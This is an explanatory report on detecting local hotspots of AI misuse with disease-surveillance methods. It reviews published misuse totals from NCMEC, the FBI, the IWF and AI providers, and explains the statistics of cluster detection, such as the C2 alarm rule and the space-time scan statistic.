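# Can local, near real-time monitoring find AI misuse that national totals hide?

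## What misuse monitoring counts, and at what level of detail

Misuse monitoring is the ongoing count of cases in which people use AI systems to do harm or to break the rules of the company that runs the system (the provider). Police forces, child protection hotlines and providers all keep such counts, but they mostly publish totals for a country or the whole world over six months or a year. Public health agencies long relied on similar totals for disease, and learned that a city's figure can stay flat while one neighbourhood has an outbreak. Over the past 25 years they have built systems that count cases by small area and by day, and the same approach might work for AI misuse.

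Suppose a country records about 400 cases of AI-assisted fraud a week. One week, 40 of them come from a single district that normally has two, but counts elsewhere are slightly lower, so the national total stays the same. A rise can also occur within a group of accounts that isn't tied to a place. For example, the people behind a few hundred accounts that share a sign-up week and a handful of payment cards might start producing scam scripts. The provider could detect either rise within hours if it counts cases by district and by group of accounts, and if someone checks those counts. Everyone else would have to wait for an annual total, in which neither rise would be visible.

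### Surveillance and its vocabulary

In public health, surveillance means counting disease continuously in order to act on the count. According to Healthbeat's *How AI can make infectious disease surveillance smarter, faster, and more useful* (2025), governments use it to track how much disease a population has, detect outbreaks, and check whether control programmes work. Traditional surveillance relies on laboratory reports. Each American state keeps a list of notifiable diseases. A sick patient sees a doctor, the doctor sends a specimen to a laboratory, and the laboratory reports a positive result for a listed disease to the health department. Each step takes time, but the health department receives confirmed cases.

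An *aggregate* is a total or average over a large population or a long period, such as a national yearly count. *Disaggregated data* are the same cases counted in small units, such as by district and day, or by account group and hour. A *cluster* is a set of cases that are closer together, in place, time or some other respect, than chance would explain. For AI misuse, a more convenient term is *hotspot*, meaning a region, account group or time window in which misuse is well above its expected level.

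To know what level to expect, one usually needs a *denominator*, the number of people, accounts or conversations in which a case could have occurred. Fifty suspicious conversations in a region are a much higher rate if a thousand people there use the system than if a million do. Denominators can be hard to get. Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues (2005), in *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection*, point out that nobody can define the catchment area of an emergency department, and that people differ in how readily they go to one. Total visits, or total sales for pharmacy data, can stand in for the missing population. But a sales promotion or an allergy season changes the total, which can hide a real rise in sales of diarrhoea medicine or create a false one. A provider that divided suspicious conversations by all conversations would have the same problem in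 the week of a product launch.

### Syndromic surveillance: New York after 2001

*Syndromic surveillance* is the daily tracking of early, unconfirmed signs of illness, before any diagnosis. Interest in it grew after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Syndromic Surveillance*. Health officials feared that a biological attack would first appear as people with fever in different hospitals, none of whom would seem unusual to the doctor on duty, and that waiting for laboratory results would waste days.

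New York City's health department built one of the early systems on data that hospitals were already recording. Every day, each participating hospital sent a file listing the time of each emergency visit from the previous day, the patient's age, gender and home zip code, and the "chief complaint", a free-text note of what the patient said was wrong. A program searched the notes for strings of letters that pointed to a syndrome such as diarrhoea or fever, and analysts looked for unusual increases. Kulldorff and colleagues report that by November 2002 the system covered 38 of the city's 66 emergency departments, which handled an estimated 75% of emergency visits. Each day's data were ready 8 to 12 hours after the day ended.

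Local detail mattered as well as speed. Most detection methods at the time tracked a single series of counts, and Kulldorff and colleagues warn that such methods suit an outbreak that strikes a whole region at once but may be late to detect one that starts locally. New York could do better because its files included 183 zip codes. The choice of spatial unit was still a guess about how an outbreak would spread. The department analysed the same visits a second time by hospital address, since people who fall ill at work may go to a hospital far from home.

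The older system for influenza was much slower. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US federal health agency, relied on volunteer doctors whose counts closed each Saturday. *Applying a New Model for Sharing Population Health Data* (Olson, Paladini and colleagues, 2011) reports that the doctors typically entered their numbers by hand the following week, and that the CDC put regional percentages on its website by the end of that week. A Sunday visit to a doctor could therefore take nearly two weeks to appear in the published figures, compared with about half a day in New York.

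Olson and colleagues record doubts about whether syndromic systems could detect an outbreak first, and complaints that they took money and staff from the surveillance of ordinary notifiable diseases. Departments that had built the systems increasingly used them for purposes other than detecting bioterrorism, mainly tracking influenza each winter. The method still spread, and the CDC's national programme now receives 9.6 million electronic messages a day from more than 7,200 health care facilities across all 50 states.

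### What "local" and "fast" mean for AI misuse

In AI misuse monitoring, "local" can refer to a region, an account cohort or a time window. It has to cover more than geography because AI misuse may not be concentrated in one place. Disease outbreaks usually are, because people infect one another, or drink the same water, where they live and work. A *region* can be a country, state or city, but a fraudster and the victim may live on different continents, so a count by victim's address will not match a count by user's address. An *account cohort* is a group of accounts linked by shared features such as payment method, infrastructure, sign-up date or behaviour. A *time window* can be one night or the week after a new model comes out. A hotspot may be local in one or more of these senses.

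The speed of a monitoring system depends on how soon data arrive after an event and how often someone analyses them. New York's system was fast in both respects, with a delay of half a day and an analysis every day. A provider whose records arrive instantly but who totals them only twice a year is slow to catch a hotspot.

### The totals that exist now

The largest published numbers concern child sexual abuse. US companies that become aware of such material must by law report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* links 1.5 million of the year's 21.3 million reports to generative AI. More than 1.1 million of those came from one company, Amazon AI Services, which had detected possible abuse images in datasets for training AI models. Amazon's reports contained no usable information about an offender or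 a victim. Just over 182,000 reports concerned offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material.

This makes the trend easy to misread. In September 2025 NCMEC released half-year figures for the first time, so that the public would not have to wait until the end of the year. According to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025), AI-linked reports rose from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. But without Amazon's reports, the total for all of 2025 is only about 400,000. At least part of the sixty-fold increase therefore probably came from Amazon checking its training data. The research institute Childlight gives a 2025 total of "more than 400,000" in EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026), which looks like the same count without Amazon's reports.

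NCMEC publishes tables by state and by country, though for all reports together and not for the AI-linked ones. A regional AI table would have large holes in it anyway. NCMEC names twelve companies for which more than half of the 2025 reports lacked enough information to tell where the offence took place, and four of them are AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and X.AI. (It adds that reports from Amazon and X.AI improved significantly in early 2026.)

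The main US source on fraud is the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where victims file complaints. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) was the first to put a figure on AI-related losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The report records 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893 million in losses, of which $632 million went to investment scams. A complaint counts as AI-related only if it mentions AI, so the total leaves out victims who never suspected a cloned voice. Losses to all investment scams were far larger, at over $8 billion, and the FBI infers from this that many victims do not realise AI was involved.

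The FBI breaks down AI complaints by crime type and gives separate figures for children and for people over 60. It does not break them down by state, although it does so for cryptocurrency complaints and must have most of the data, since the form asks complainants where they live. A daily state table may not be much use, because the yearly total averages about 61 complaints a day, or little more than one per state.

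The Consumer Federation of America estimates that AI-enabled fraud cost Americans $6.3 billion in 2025, in a study summarised by beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The estimate builds on the FBI's data, not a survey of households. It is about seven times the FBI's figure for AI, and the federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's. The AI number may therefore be little more than the FBI's complaint data multiplied by a constant, in which case it would add no information about where or when the fraud happened.

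Britain has smaller counts that come out sooner. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse images online and works to have them removed, identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. Under-18s can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. In the same six months, they made 420 reports of images they believed to be fake, more than in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those fakes will have come from ordinary image editing.

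Providers also publish their own totals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The grounds for a ban include harmful use, other breaches of the terms of service, and use from a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic does not break the total down by reason or region, so readers cannot tell what caused the nearly eightfold rise in half a year. It also reversed 42,000 bans on appeal, so the total includes some mistaken bans.

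OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline for the same half-year, again without regions. This figure counts reports rather than offenders. OpenAI explained with its figures for early 2025 that it may file several reports on one user or one image, and that follow-up reports add to the number.

| Count | Period | Public by | Age of the oldest case by then | Place given for AI cases |
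|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crime complaints that mention AI | 2025 | 7 April 2026 | 15 months | None |
| AI-linked CyberTipline reports | 2025 | 31 March 2026 (first figures for the year) | 15 months | None; states and countries only for all reports together |
| AI-generated abuse images found by the IWF | January–June 2026 | October 2026 | 9 months | None in the headline count |
| Accounts banned by Anthropic | January–June 2026 | 23 July 2026 | Almost 7 months | None |

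The CyberTipline date is for NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), a preview of the year's data. The delays are mostly in publishing. NCMEC passes urgent reports to the police as it finds them, more than 53,000 in 2025, and the FBI receives thousands of complaints every day. Both organisations could count by the week, but the public gets yearly or half-yearly totals.

### What providers hold and what they publish

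Providers are best placed to see a hotspot. They know which account sent which request and when, how the customer pays, and roughly where the connection comes from. Providers don't publish how finely they record this, but their investigators can evidently reconstruct events in detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that one intruder took roughly three hours to get from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems.

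That document, published in September 2026, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It is the richest kind of public evidence on AI misuse, but it is unsuited to finding hotspots. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it identified, and examples chosen because they are unusual can't be used to calculate a rate. Case reports in medical journals have the same limit. A detailed description of one unusual patient helps doctors learn what a disease can do, but it doesn't show how many people in Leeds have the disease this week.

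Selection begins with how investigators find cases, before anyone writes them up. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists several ways its investigators find suspicious activity: detection tools, the enforcement team, outside partners and public sources. A partner's tip leads them to the networks that partner watches. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), which also consists of case studies, reports that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that some operators switch AI models between tasks. Each provider's records may therefore hold only part of a cluster, a difficulty hospitals also face. New York could work with 38 hospitals because they all sent their files to the same office. AI providers share intelligence on particular cases, but this falls far short of a common daily count.

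No provider or regulator appears to have published a test of hotspot detection for AI misuse by region and day, so the answer has to be pieced together from indirect evidence about AI and from disease surveillance, which has a long record of successes and failures. The nearest attempt is *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, in which Abraham, Chen and colleagues use public databases of AI incidents and borrow from epidemic surveillance to sort the history of a type of incident into phases. For self-driving cars, they checked the result against reports that California requires companies to file. The two agreed barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.062 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They argue that incident counts mix the true rate of harm with the scale of deployment, reporting delays and press attention. Breaking the same data down more finely would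 leave all of these problems in place.

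## How a national total hides a local rise

Where the data are sound, counting by area can make a local rise far easier to see. In an invented example, a country has 200 areas, and a provider's software automatically flags possible misuse in conversations about 50 times a day in each area. The national total is therefore about 10,000 flags a day. If flags arrive independently of one another and at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), the standard deviation, which measures how far a count typically strays from its average, is the square root of that average. This is 100 for the country and about 7 for one area.

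One day, the flags in a single area triple, from 50 to 150. The national total rises to 10,100, which is one standard deviation above average. Chance alone pushes the total at least that high on about one day in six, so the rise would not attract attention. The same 100 extra flags put the area's own count about 14 standard deviations above average, which chance would almost never do.

Adding up N equal areas multiplies the random variation by the square root of N, while a rise in one area stays the same size. For the national total to climb by three standard deviations, a common alarm threshold, this one area would need 300 extra flags, bringing it to seven times its usual number.

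### Swings that all areas share

Real counts vary more than a Poisson process. To compare outbreak detection methods, Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, simulated daily counts that resembled the 12,000 or so series England's public health agency analysed every day. In a Poisson process the variance (the square of the standard deviation) equals the average, but in some of the simulated series it was four times the average. That would double both standard deviations in the example, so the rise would be half a standard deviation nationally and about 7 locally, which is still unmistakable.

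Swings that affect every area at once make the rise even harder to see in the national total, because adding areas together doesn't average them out. If flags in every area rise and fall together by 5% from day to day, the national standard deviation grows from 100 to about 510, and the rise is only a fifth of a standard deviation. The area's own standard deviation grows only from 7.1 to 7.5, so the rise there is still about 13 standard deviations.

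A 5% swing is small for health data. Buckingham-Jeffery, Morbey and colleagues (2017), in *Correcting for day of the week and public holiday effects*, found that English family doctors recorded 25% more consultations for gastroenteritis on a Monday than on an average working day, and 30% more for severe asthma. Calls to England's telephone health line almost double at weekends. In the example, a 25% swing would be 2,500 flags, 25 times the local rise.

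Software can subtract a regular weekly pattern, but the correction introduces errors. The usual seven-day average drops for a week around a public holiday, when doctors' surgeries close, and this could mask a real increase. When Buckingham-Jeffery and colleagues looked at the asthma data available one week after a holiday, the same average showed a rising trend that wasn't in the consultations. They fixed this by giving each kind of day its own scaling factor. An AI provider would find that harder, since product launches and outages don't follow a calendar.

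Large counts seem to be harder to monitor in practice. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* reports that false alarm rates across 959 diseases rose substantially with the usual number of cases. Rare diseases still produced the most false alarms in total because there were so many of them, and anyone who monitors hundreds of small areas will have the same problem.

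### Bursts, cancellation and changes in the mix of users

Averaging over time dilutes a rise just as averaging over places does. Suppose the area with 50 flags a day has 150 a day for three days and then returns to normal. Its yearly count rises from 18,250 to 18,550, or 1.6%. The national yearly count of 3.65 million rises by less than 0.01%. A yearly table would therefore hide the burst even if it listed every area separately.

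A fall in one place can also cancel a rise in another, for example if a provider bans a fraud ring in one city on the day flags in another city go from 50 to 150. Something similar happened with Covid-19 in the United States in spring 2020. In *U.S. infection rate rising outside New York as states open up*, Forster, Johnson and Stobbe (2020) calculated that new cases fell from 9.3 to 8.6 per 100,000 people in the three weeks to 4 May. Without the New York metropolitan area, the rate rose from 6.2 to 7.5. New York's rate must have dropped by roughly half, and it had started so high that the drop outweighed an increase among the other 300 million or so people. Wider testing probably explained part of the increase, though a public health researcher they interviewed was sure it didn't explain all of it.

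The third problem affects rates, which many people would consider safer than raw counts. Suppose a provider has two groups of users. People who chat with the model draw 1 flag per 1,000 conversations, and developers who build software on it draw 10 per 1,000. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Month | Chat conversations | Flags per 1,000 | Developer conversations | Flags per 1,000 | Overall flags per 1,000 |
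|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 900,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 10 | 1.9 |
| April | 700,000 | 1 | 300,000 | 10 | 3.7 |
| May | 970,000 | 1.2 | 30,000 | 12 | 1.5 |

In April the overall rate almost doubles because developers account for more of the conversations, although neither group behaves any worse than before. In May both groups' rates are 20% higher than in March, yet the overall rate is 20% lower because most of the developers have left. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*, and many use the name for the April case too. Counting by region doesn't solve the problem, because a district where a software company connects a new product to the model would look like a hotspot even if nobody there had changed their behaviour. To tell whether behaviour had changed, the provider would have to compare users of the same kind, such as developers with other developers.

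### Where the boundaries fall

The example so far assumed that all 100 extra flags fell inside one area. If their source sits at a corner where four areas meet, each area might get 25 of them, a rise of 3.5 standard deviations. Chance alone produces a rise that large somewhere among 200 areas every week or two, so splitting the flags this way makes an obvious cluster hard to tell from chance.

Geographers call this the *modifiable areal unit problem*, meaning that the pattern in a map of counts depends partly on boundaries drawn for other reasons. *Use of Space–Time Models to Investigate the Stability of Patterns of Disease* adds that strong patterns are hard to hide with any choice of units, but that the choice matters more for small effects, which are the main concern of early detection.

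The choice of time unit also affects which clusters a search finds. Cheng and Adepeju (2014), in *Modifiable Temporal Unit Problem (MTUP) and Its Effect on Space-Time Cluster Detection*, searched a year of police records from the London borough of Camden for clusters of crime, counting by day, then by week, then by month. They found one significant burglary cluster at each scale, but in a different place each time. One burglary cluster appeared only if weeks started on a Tuesday or a Saturday. Shoplifting and violence were more stable, each with four clusters that appeared at all three scales. The coarser units tended to turn up additional clusters, but there was no list of true clusters to show which of these were real. Cheng and Adepeju suggest trusting the clusters that persist across scales. A provider could check for these easily by running the same search with several sizes of area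 and several lengths of time window.

### Outbreaks behind a reassuring average

In June 2020, Covid-19 was receding in England, but not in Leicester, a city of about 355,000 people in the East Midlands. Public Health England's *Preliminary investigation into COVID-19 exceedances in Leicester (June 2020)* (2020) reports that England had 6.7 new cases per 100,000 people in the week of 21 to 27 June, down from 10.7 the week before. Leicester had 135.7, about 20 times the national rate, and its rate had barely fallen. Bradford had the second-highest rate, at 42.8.

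Regional figures hid Leicester's outbreak much as the national ones did. From the start of the epidemic to 24 June, Leicester recorded 90.5 cases per 10,000 people, while the East Midlands recorded 41.7, slightly fewer than England's 42.8. Leicester had only 7% of the region's people, so including it raised the regional rate by only about a tenth, from about 38 to 41.7. According to The BMJ's *We must rapidly learn lessons from Leicester's local lockdown* (2020), the region had the second lowest rate in the country until June. Leicester then accounted for 10% of England's cases in a single week and became the first English city to go into a strict local lockdown.

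Public Health England acknowledged that some of Leicester's rise came from extra testing. But the share of tests that were positive also rose, from about 5% to about 15% among people under 19, and more testing would not normally cause that. The agency also warned that reporting boundaries might hide an outbreak that straddled the East Midlands and the East of England.

Averages can also hide the risk of an outbreak before any cases occur. In the 2024–25 school year, 93.2% of Texas kindergarteners had their measles vaccination, not far below the 95% that would stop the disease from spreading. Crisp, Milton and colleagues (2026) report in *Notes from the Field* that coverage ranged from 77.3% to 94.6% in the counties where measles broke out in January 2025. In Gaines County, which had 69% of the early cases, coverage was 82.0%, according to *Modeling the Impact of MMR Vaccination Strategies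 on Measles Outbreaks in Texas*. The outbreak reached 762 confirmed cases and killed two people.

Bangladesh had a much larger measles epidemic in 2026, with 20,006 confirmed cases by mid-September. Bhuiya, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *The Impermanence of Public Health Gains*, blame it partly on the "fallacy of the average". National vaccination figures had often stayed above 90%, but a 2019 survey found 86.8% coverage in Dhaka district and only 75% in the city's slums, where cases later concentrated. Low coverage in some areas can't be the whole explanation, because vaccine had run short nationwide and the disease reached all 64 districts.

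A handful of cases can also stand out in a small area because the baseline is low. In August 2016, Massachusetts learned of five new HIV diagnoses among people who inject drugs in the city of Lawrence, which had averaged one a month. If diagnoses followed a Poisson process, five or more in a month would happen by chance about once in 23 years. The state investigated and had linked 166 people to the outbreak by June 2019 (Randall, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022, *An outbreak of HIV infection among people who inject drugs*). Earlier statewide figures had not pointed to an outbreak, since reported infections fell by 47% overall and by 91% among people who inject drugs between 2000 and 2014.

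### Finer data do not always help

In *Influence of Spatial Resolution on Space-Time Disease Cluster Detection*, Jones and Kulldorff (2012) tested whether smaller geographic units improve outbreak detection, using insurance claims for 122,500 viral lung infections in Tennessee. They created 10,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 cases each and inserted an artificial outbreak into each one. The outbreaks lasted up to three months and had a random location, size and intensity. They then made two less precise copies of every dataset, placing each patient at the centre of their ZIP code in one and at the centre of their county in the other. They searched all 30,000 datasets with a scan statistic, a method that compares many overlapping windows of place and time to find the most unusual one.

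Blurring made little difference to *power*, the share of datasets in which the search found a significant cluster. On average, power fell by about 1.4% with ZIP codes and 2.0% with counties. This measure counts any significant cluster, even one in the wrong place. When Jones and Kulldorff required the detected cluster to be close to the true one, the losses were 1.8% and 7.1%.

Blurring the locations made the detected clusters less precise. Clusters found in ZIP code and county data contained about 19% more of the outbreak's cases, but also many more unrelated cases. The share of cases in a cluster that belonged to the outbreak fell by 25.8% with ZIP codes and 37.3% with counties. For small outbreaks, up to 16 km in radius, that share was below 5% in the county data, so an investigator who followed up such an alert would spend almost all of their time on unrelated patients.

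Small outbreaks were also hard to find at any resolution. The power to detect them never exceeded 26%, even with exact addresses and a tenfold risk. A small patch of Tennessee contains few people, so it probably produced too few extra cases among the 1,000 for even precise locations to reveal the outbreak reliably.

Jones and Kulldorff compared exact addresses with 617 ZIP codes and 95 counties, and even the county data is a detailed breakdown. They did not test a single statewide figure, and could not have, because their method compares places with each other. Their results therefore don't justify relying on national totals. Most public figures on AI misuse have no regional breakdown, so going from one total to a hundred areas probably matters much more than going from a hundred areas to exact locations.

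Other simulations found larger losses from blurring. Ozonoff, Jeffery and colleagues (2007), in *Effect of spatial resolution on cluster detection*, scattered 90 cases over a disc, packed another 10 into a small square, and moved them all to the points of increasingly coarse grids. The scan found nearly every cluster in the right place with exact positions, but only about 40% with the coarsest grid. Using any grid at all raised the share of runs that reported a cluster in the wrong place from about 2% to nearly 20%. Olson, Grannis and Mandl (2007), in *Privacy Protection versus Cluster Detection in Spatial Epidemiology*, added artificial outbreaks of ten patients to real emergency visits at a city children's hospital. The scan found a significant cluster in 73% of runs with exact addresses and in 45% with ZIP code centres, and ZIP codes did particularly badly when an outbreak crossed a boundary.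 This loss matters because health agencies often blur locations to protect patients' privacy.

Jones and Kulldorff attribute their disagreement with Ozonoff and colleagues to the design of the earlier simulations, which always had ten cluster cases in a hundred, a very high local risk and no time dimension. The size of the outbreaks relative to the units probably matters too. In Tennessee, an outbreak of average radius covered about the area of three and a half counties, so even county data could show its outline. The clusters on the disc ranged from smaller than a Boston census tract to about the size of a small ZIP code, so a single cell of a coarse grid could contain a whole cluster. Jeffery, Ozonoff and Pagano (2014), in *The effect of spatial aggregation on performance*, later found the same tendency in disease maps, which lost less accuracy from blurring when the high-risk area extended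 over several units.

Units can also be too small. Suppose the area from the invented example, which has 50 flags a day, is split into 50 neighbourhoods with one flag each. If the extra 100 flags are spread evenly, every neighbourhood goes from one flag to three. But if the rest of the country is split the same way, about 800 of its 10,000 neighbourhoods will have three or more flags on a normal day. Someone checking neighbourhoods one at a time would see nothing unusual, and would have to add the neighbourhoods back together to find the rise.

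Some rises have no local centre. Lougheed (2005), in *BREAKING THE CODE*, gives the example of an infection that spreads on the subway, whose victims live all over the city and go to different hospitals. In the invented country, suppose a new trick for getting around a model's safeguards circulates online and adds five flags a day in each of the 200 areas. The rise is less than one standard deviation in each area, but the national total gains 1,000 flags a day, which is 10 standard deviations if the counts are Poisson and about 2 if they also share the 5% daily swings. A provider that monitored only individual areas would miss this rise, so it needs the national count as well.

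## How statistics pick out a cluster

A provider that checks every area every day will get false alarms, because chance alone pushes some counts up. If counts are normally distributed and the limit is three standard deviations above average, a single area exceeds it by chance only about once in two years. But with 200 areas, the provider should expect 0.27 false alarms a day, or roughly 100 a year. Flag counts would produce somewhat more false alarms, because Poisson counts stray further above their average than below it. If each area averages 50 flags a day, the total is nearly 150 a year. At the same limit, the 12,000 or so series that England's health agency analyses would produce about 16 false alarms a day, even with normally distributed counts.

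Statisticians call this the *multiple testing* problem. Raising the limit to 4.2 standard deviations would cut the 100 false alarms to about one a year, but the provider would then miss smaller rises. The provider also has to check groups of neighbouring areas and periods of several days to catch clusters that straddle a boundary or build up slowly, which adds more comparisons. Kulldorff and colleagues warn that running a separate alarm on each of many overlapping areas generates far more false signals than the stated significance level implies. Their scan statistic avoids this by testing all the overlapping areas and periods together. Many health agencies also use simpler rules that follow one series of counts at a time.

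### Rules for a single series

One of the best-known alarm rules is C2, part of the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), a set of rules that the CDC adopted after the attacks of September 2001. C2 takes yesterday's count, subtracts the mean of a seven-day baseline and divides the result by the standard deviation of those seven days. It raises an alarm if the answer is 3 or more. In the formula that Noufaily and colleagues give, the baseline ends three days before the day being tested. The two-day gap keeps the first days of an outbreak from raising the baseline and hiding the days that follow.

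Suppose an area's seven baseline days had 48, 55, 43, 52, 50, 57 and 45 flags. The mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 5.1, so C2 raises an alarm at 66 flags. But seven days are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If this area's flags follow a Poisson process with an average of 50, the true standard deviation is 7.1, and chance produces 66 or more flags about one day in 60. In other weeks the estimate will be too high, but this doesn't make up for the extra alarms. For normally distributed counts, C2's overall false alarm rate is about 1.5% a day, more than ten times the rate expected from a limit of three standard deviations. Across 200 areas, C2 would raise about three false alarms a day.

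If an area had no cases for seven days, the standard deviation is zero and cannot be used as a divisor, so EARS sets it to at least 0.2. A single case then counts as five standard deviations. When Mathes, Lall and colleagues tested C2 for New York's health department, they raised the minimum to 1, so such an area needs three cases to trigger an alarm (*Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, 2017). They also adjusted the counts for total emergency visits.

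C2 can run on any daily count. *What's unusual in online disease outbreak news?* applies it to the number of news reports about each disease in each country, and a provider could apply it unchanged to its daily count of flags.

Other rules use more past data. A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) adds up each day's excess over the expected level, minus a small allowance, and restarts from zero if the sum turns negative. A modest rise that lasts a week can therefore trigger it even if no single day stands out. Holt-Winters smoothing forecasts each day's count from earlier counts, giving recent days more weight and allowing for trend and season. It did best of the six single-series methods in New York's tests, though it missed most of the simulated outbreaks.

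### How the scan statistic works

Kulldorff and colleagues designed the *space–time permutation scan statistic* for New York's emergency department data. It treats each possible cluster as a cylinder standing on a map. The circular base covers a group of neighbouring areas. The height is a number of days ending with the most recent one, because the aim is to find clusters that are still active. In New York, the program centred its circles on 446 points, widened each one from a single zip code to a radius of 5 km, and tried every height from one to seven days. A wide, short cylinder fits a sudden outbreak across a large part of the city, and a narrow, tall one fits a slow outbreak in one neighbourhood.

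The program needs an expected count for every cylinder, and it calculates this from the cases themselves. For one area on one day, the formula is:

expected count = area's total × day's total ÷ grand total

The totals cover the whole study period, which was 30 days in New York. If an area had 2% of all cases during that period, its expected count for each day is 2% of that day's cases. The program adds up these expected counts for all the areas and days in the cylinder.

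The method therefore needs no denominator. An area with many residents, or with residents who go to hospital readily, has a large share of the cases throughout the period, so its expected count is also high. A busy Monday raises the expected count in every area. But the method assumes that each area's share of the cases stays the same from day to day unless there is an outbreak.

The program then gives each cylinder a score. If *c* is the number of cases in the cylinder, *μ* the expected number and *C* the number in the whole data set, the score is a likelihood ratio:

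(c/μ)^c × ((C − c)/(C − μ))^(C − c)

The ratio measures how much better the data fit a model with a higher rate inside the cylinder than a model with the same rate inside and outside. The program considers only cylinders with more cases than expected and keeps the one with the highest ratio. People usually report the ratio's natural logarithm because the ratio can be enormous.

The best of thousands or millions of cylinders will look unusual even when nothing has happened. Abrams, Kleinman and Kulldorff (2010), in *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics*, explain that there is no known formula for how high the best score should be by chance, except in the simplest cases. The program therefore uses simulation. It leaves every case in its original place and shuffles the dates among the cases, which keeps the total for each area and each day but makes any connection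 between place and time random. It does this 999 times. Each time, it repeats the entire search on the shuffled data and records the best score.

Finally, it ranks the real score among all 1,000. The *p*-value is that rank divided by 1,000, so it is 0.001 if the real score is the highest and 0.05 if it is the 50th highest. This comparison corrects for the multiple testing because each shuffled data set has as many cylinders in which a high score could arise as the real data.

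Kulldorff and colleagues also tried a cruder method, using an area's count from seven days earlier as its expected count. On a year of New York's diarrhoea data, this produced at least one "statistically significant" cluster on all 365 days, because a single day's count is noisy and the test treated it as exact. C2's seven-day baseline has a milder form of the same problem.

### A worked example

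Suppose a provider records 30,000 flags in 30 days, exactly 1,000 a day. One region accounts for 600 of them, or 2%. Its expected count is therefore 20 a day, or 40 over the last two days. In fact it had 75 in those two days, 30 on the first and 45 on the second. The log likelihood ratio is:

75 × ln(75/40) + 29,925 × ln(29,925/29,960) ≈ 47.15 − 34.98 ≈ 12.2

The program also scores the second day alone, which had 45 flags against 20 expected. That score is 11.5, so the two-day cylinder is the better candidate. The expected count of 40 for the two days is slightly too high, because it is based on all 600 of the region's flags, including the 75 from the possible outbreak. Based on the other 28 days alone, it would be 37.5.

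A log ratio of 12.2 means that the data are about 190,000 times more likely under a raised rate in this cylinder than under no difference. Because the program picked this cylinder for having the highest score in the country, the ratio means little until it is compared with the highest scores from data sets with shuffled dates. If the best cylinder reaches 12.2 in none of the 999 shuffled data sets, the *p*-value is 0.001. If it does so in four of them, it is 0.005, and if in 49, it is 0.05.

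For daily monitoring, analysts usually convert the *p*-value into a *recurrence interval*. This is how long one would monitor before chance produced a signal that strong, if there were no real cluster. If the scan runs once a day, the interval in days is 1 divided by the *p*-value. The three outcomes above correspond to 1,000, 200 and 20 days.

Scans of real data give a rough idea of where 12.2 would fall. In *A flexibly shaped space-time scan statistic for disease outbreak detection and monitoring*, Takahashi, Kulldorff and colleagues (2008) looked for clusters of respiratory illness in 385 Massachusetts ZIP codes, once with circles and once with irregular shapes. They took expected counts from a model of earlier visits. In *Detection of Acute Hepatitis C Outbreaks in California Using SaTScan*, New, McLean and colleagues (2026) ran the permutation version on a much rarer disease, with 157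 cases statewide over two years.

| Scan | Log likelihood ratio | Recurrence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, circles | 12.7 | 1,000 days |
| Massachusetts, circles | 11.7 | 200 days |
| Massachusetts, circles | 10.2 | 30 days |
| Massachusetts, irregular shapes | 16.6 | 333 days |
| Massachusetts, irregular shapes | 15.9 | 250 days |
| California, circles | 6.9 | about 620 days |

In the Massachusetts scan with circles, a score of 12.2 would have had an interval between 200 and 1,000 days. With irregular shapes, the same score would have been much less unusual, because the program had more windows to choose from and so chance produced higher scores. In California, three cases where 0.11 were expected gave a score of only 6.9 but an interval of 1.7 years. A provider therefore can't set a fixed limit on the score and has to shuffle its own data every time.

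### Choosing a recurrence interval

According to *Cluster Detection Mechanisms for Syndromic Surveillance Systems*, the recurrence interval is the most common alarm threshold in methods that search both space and time. The usual scientific standard of *p* < 0.05 is too loose for this purpose. Levin-Rector, Kulldorff and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection Using SaTScan*, calculate that it would give about 18 false signals a year for each disease. They report that New York's health department now runs the scan with a free program called SaTScan and considers signals with a recurrence interval of at least 100 days. The department regards signals as weak below one year, moderate up to five years, strong up to 100 years and very strong beyond that.

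With 999 shuffles, ranking alone can't produce an interval longer than 1,000 days. To get longer intervals, a program can run more shuffles, or it can fit a smooth curve to the simulated scores and use it to estimate the probability of more extreme ones. Abrams and colleagues studied the curve-fitting approach.

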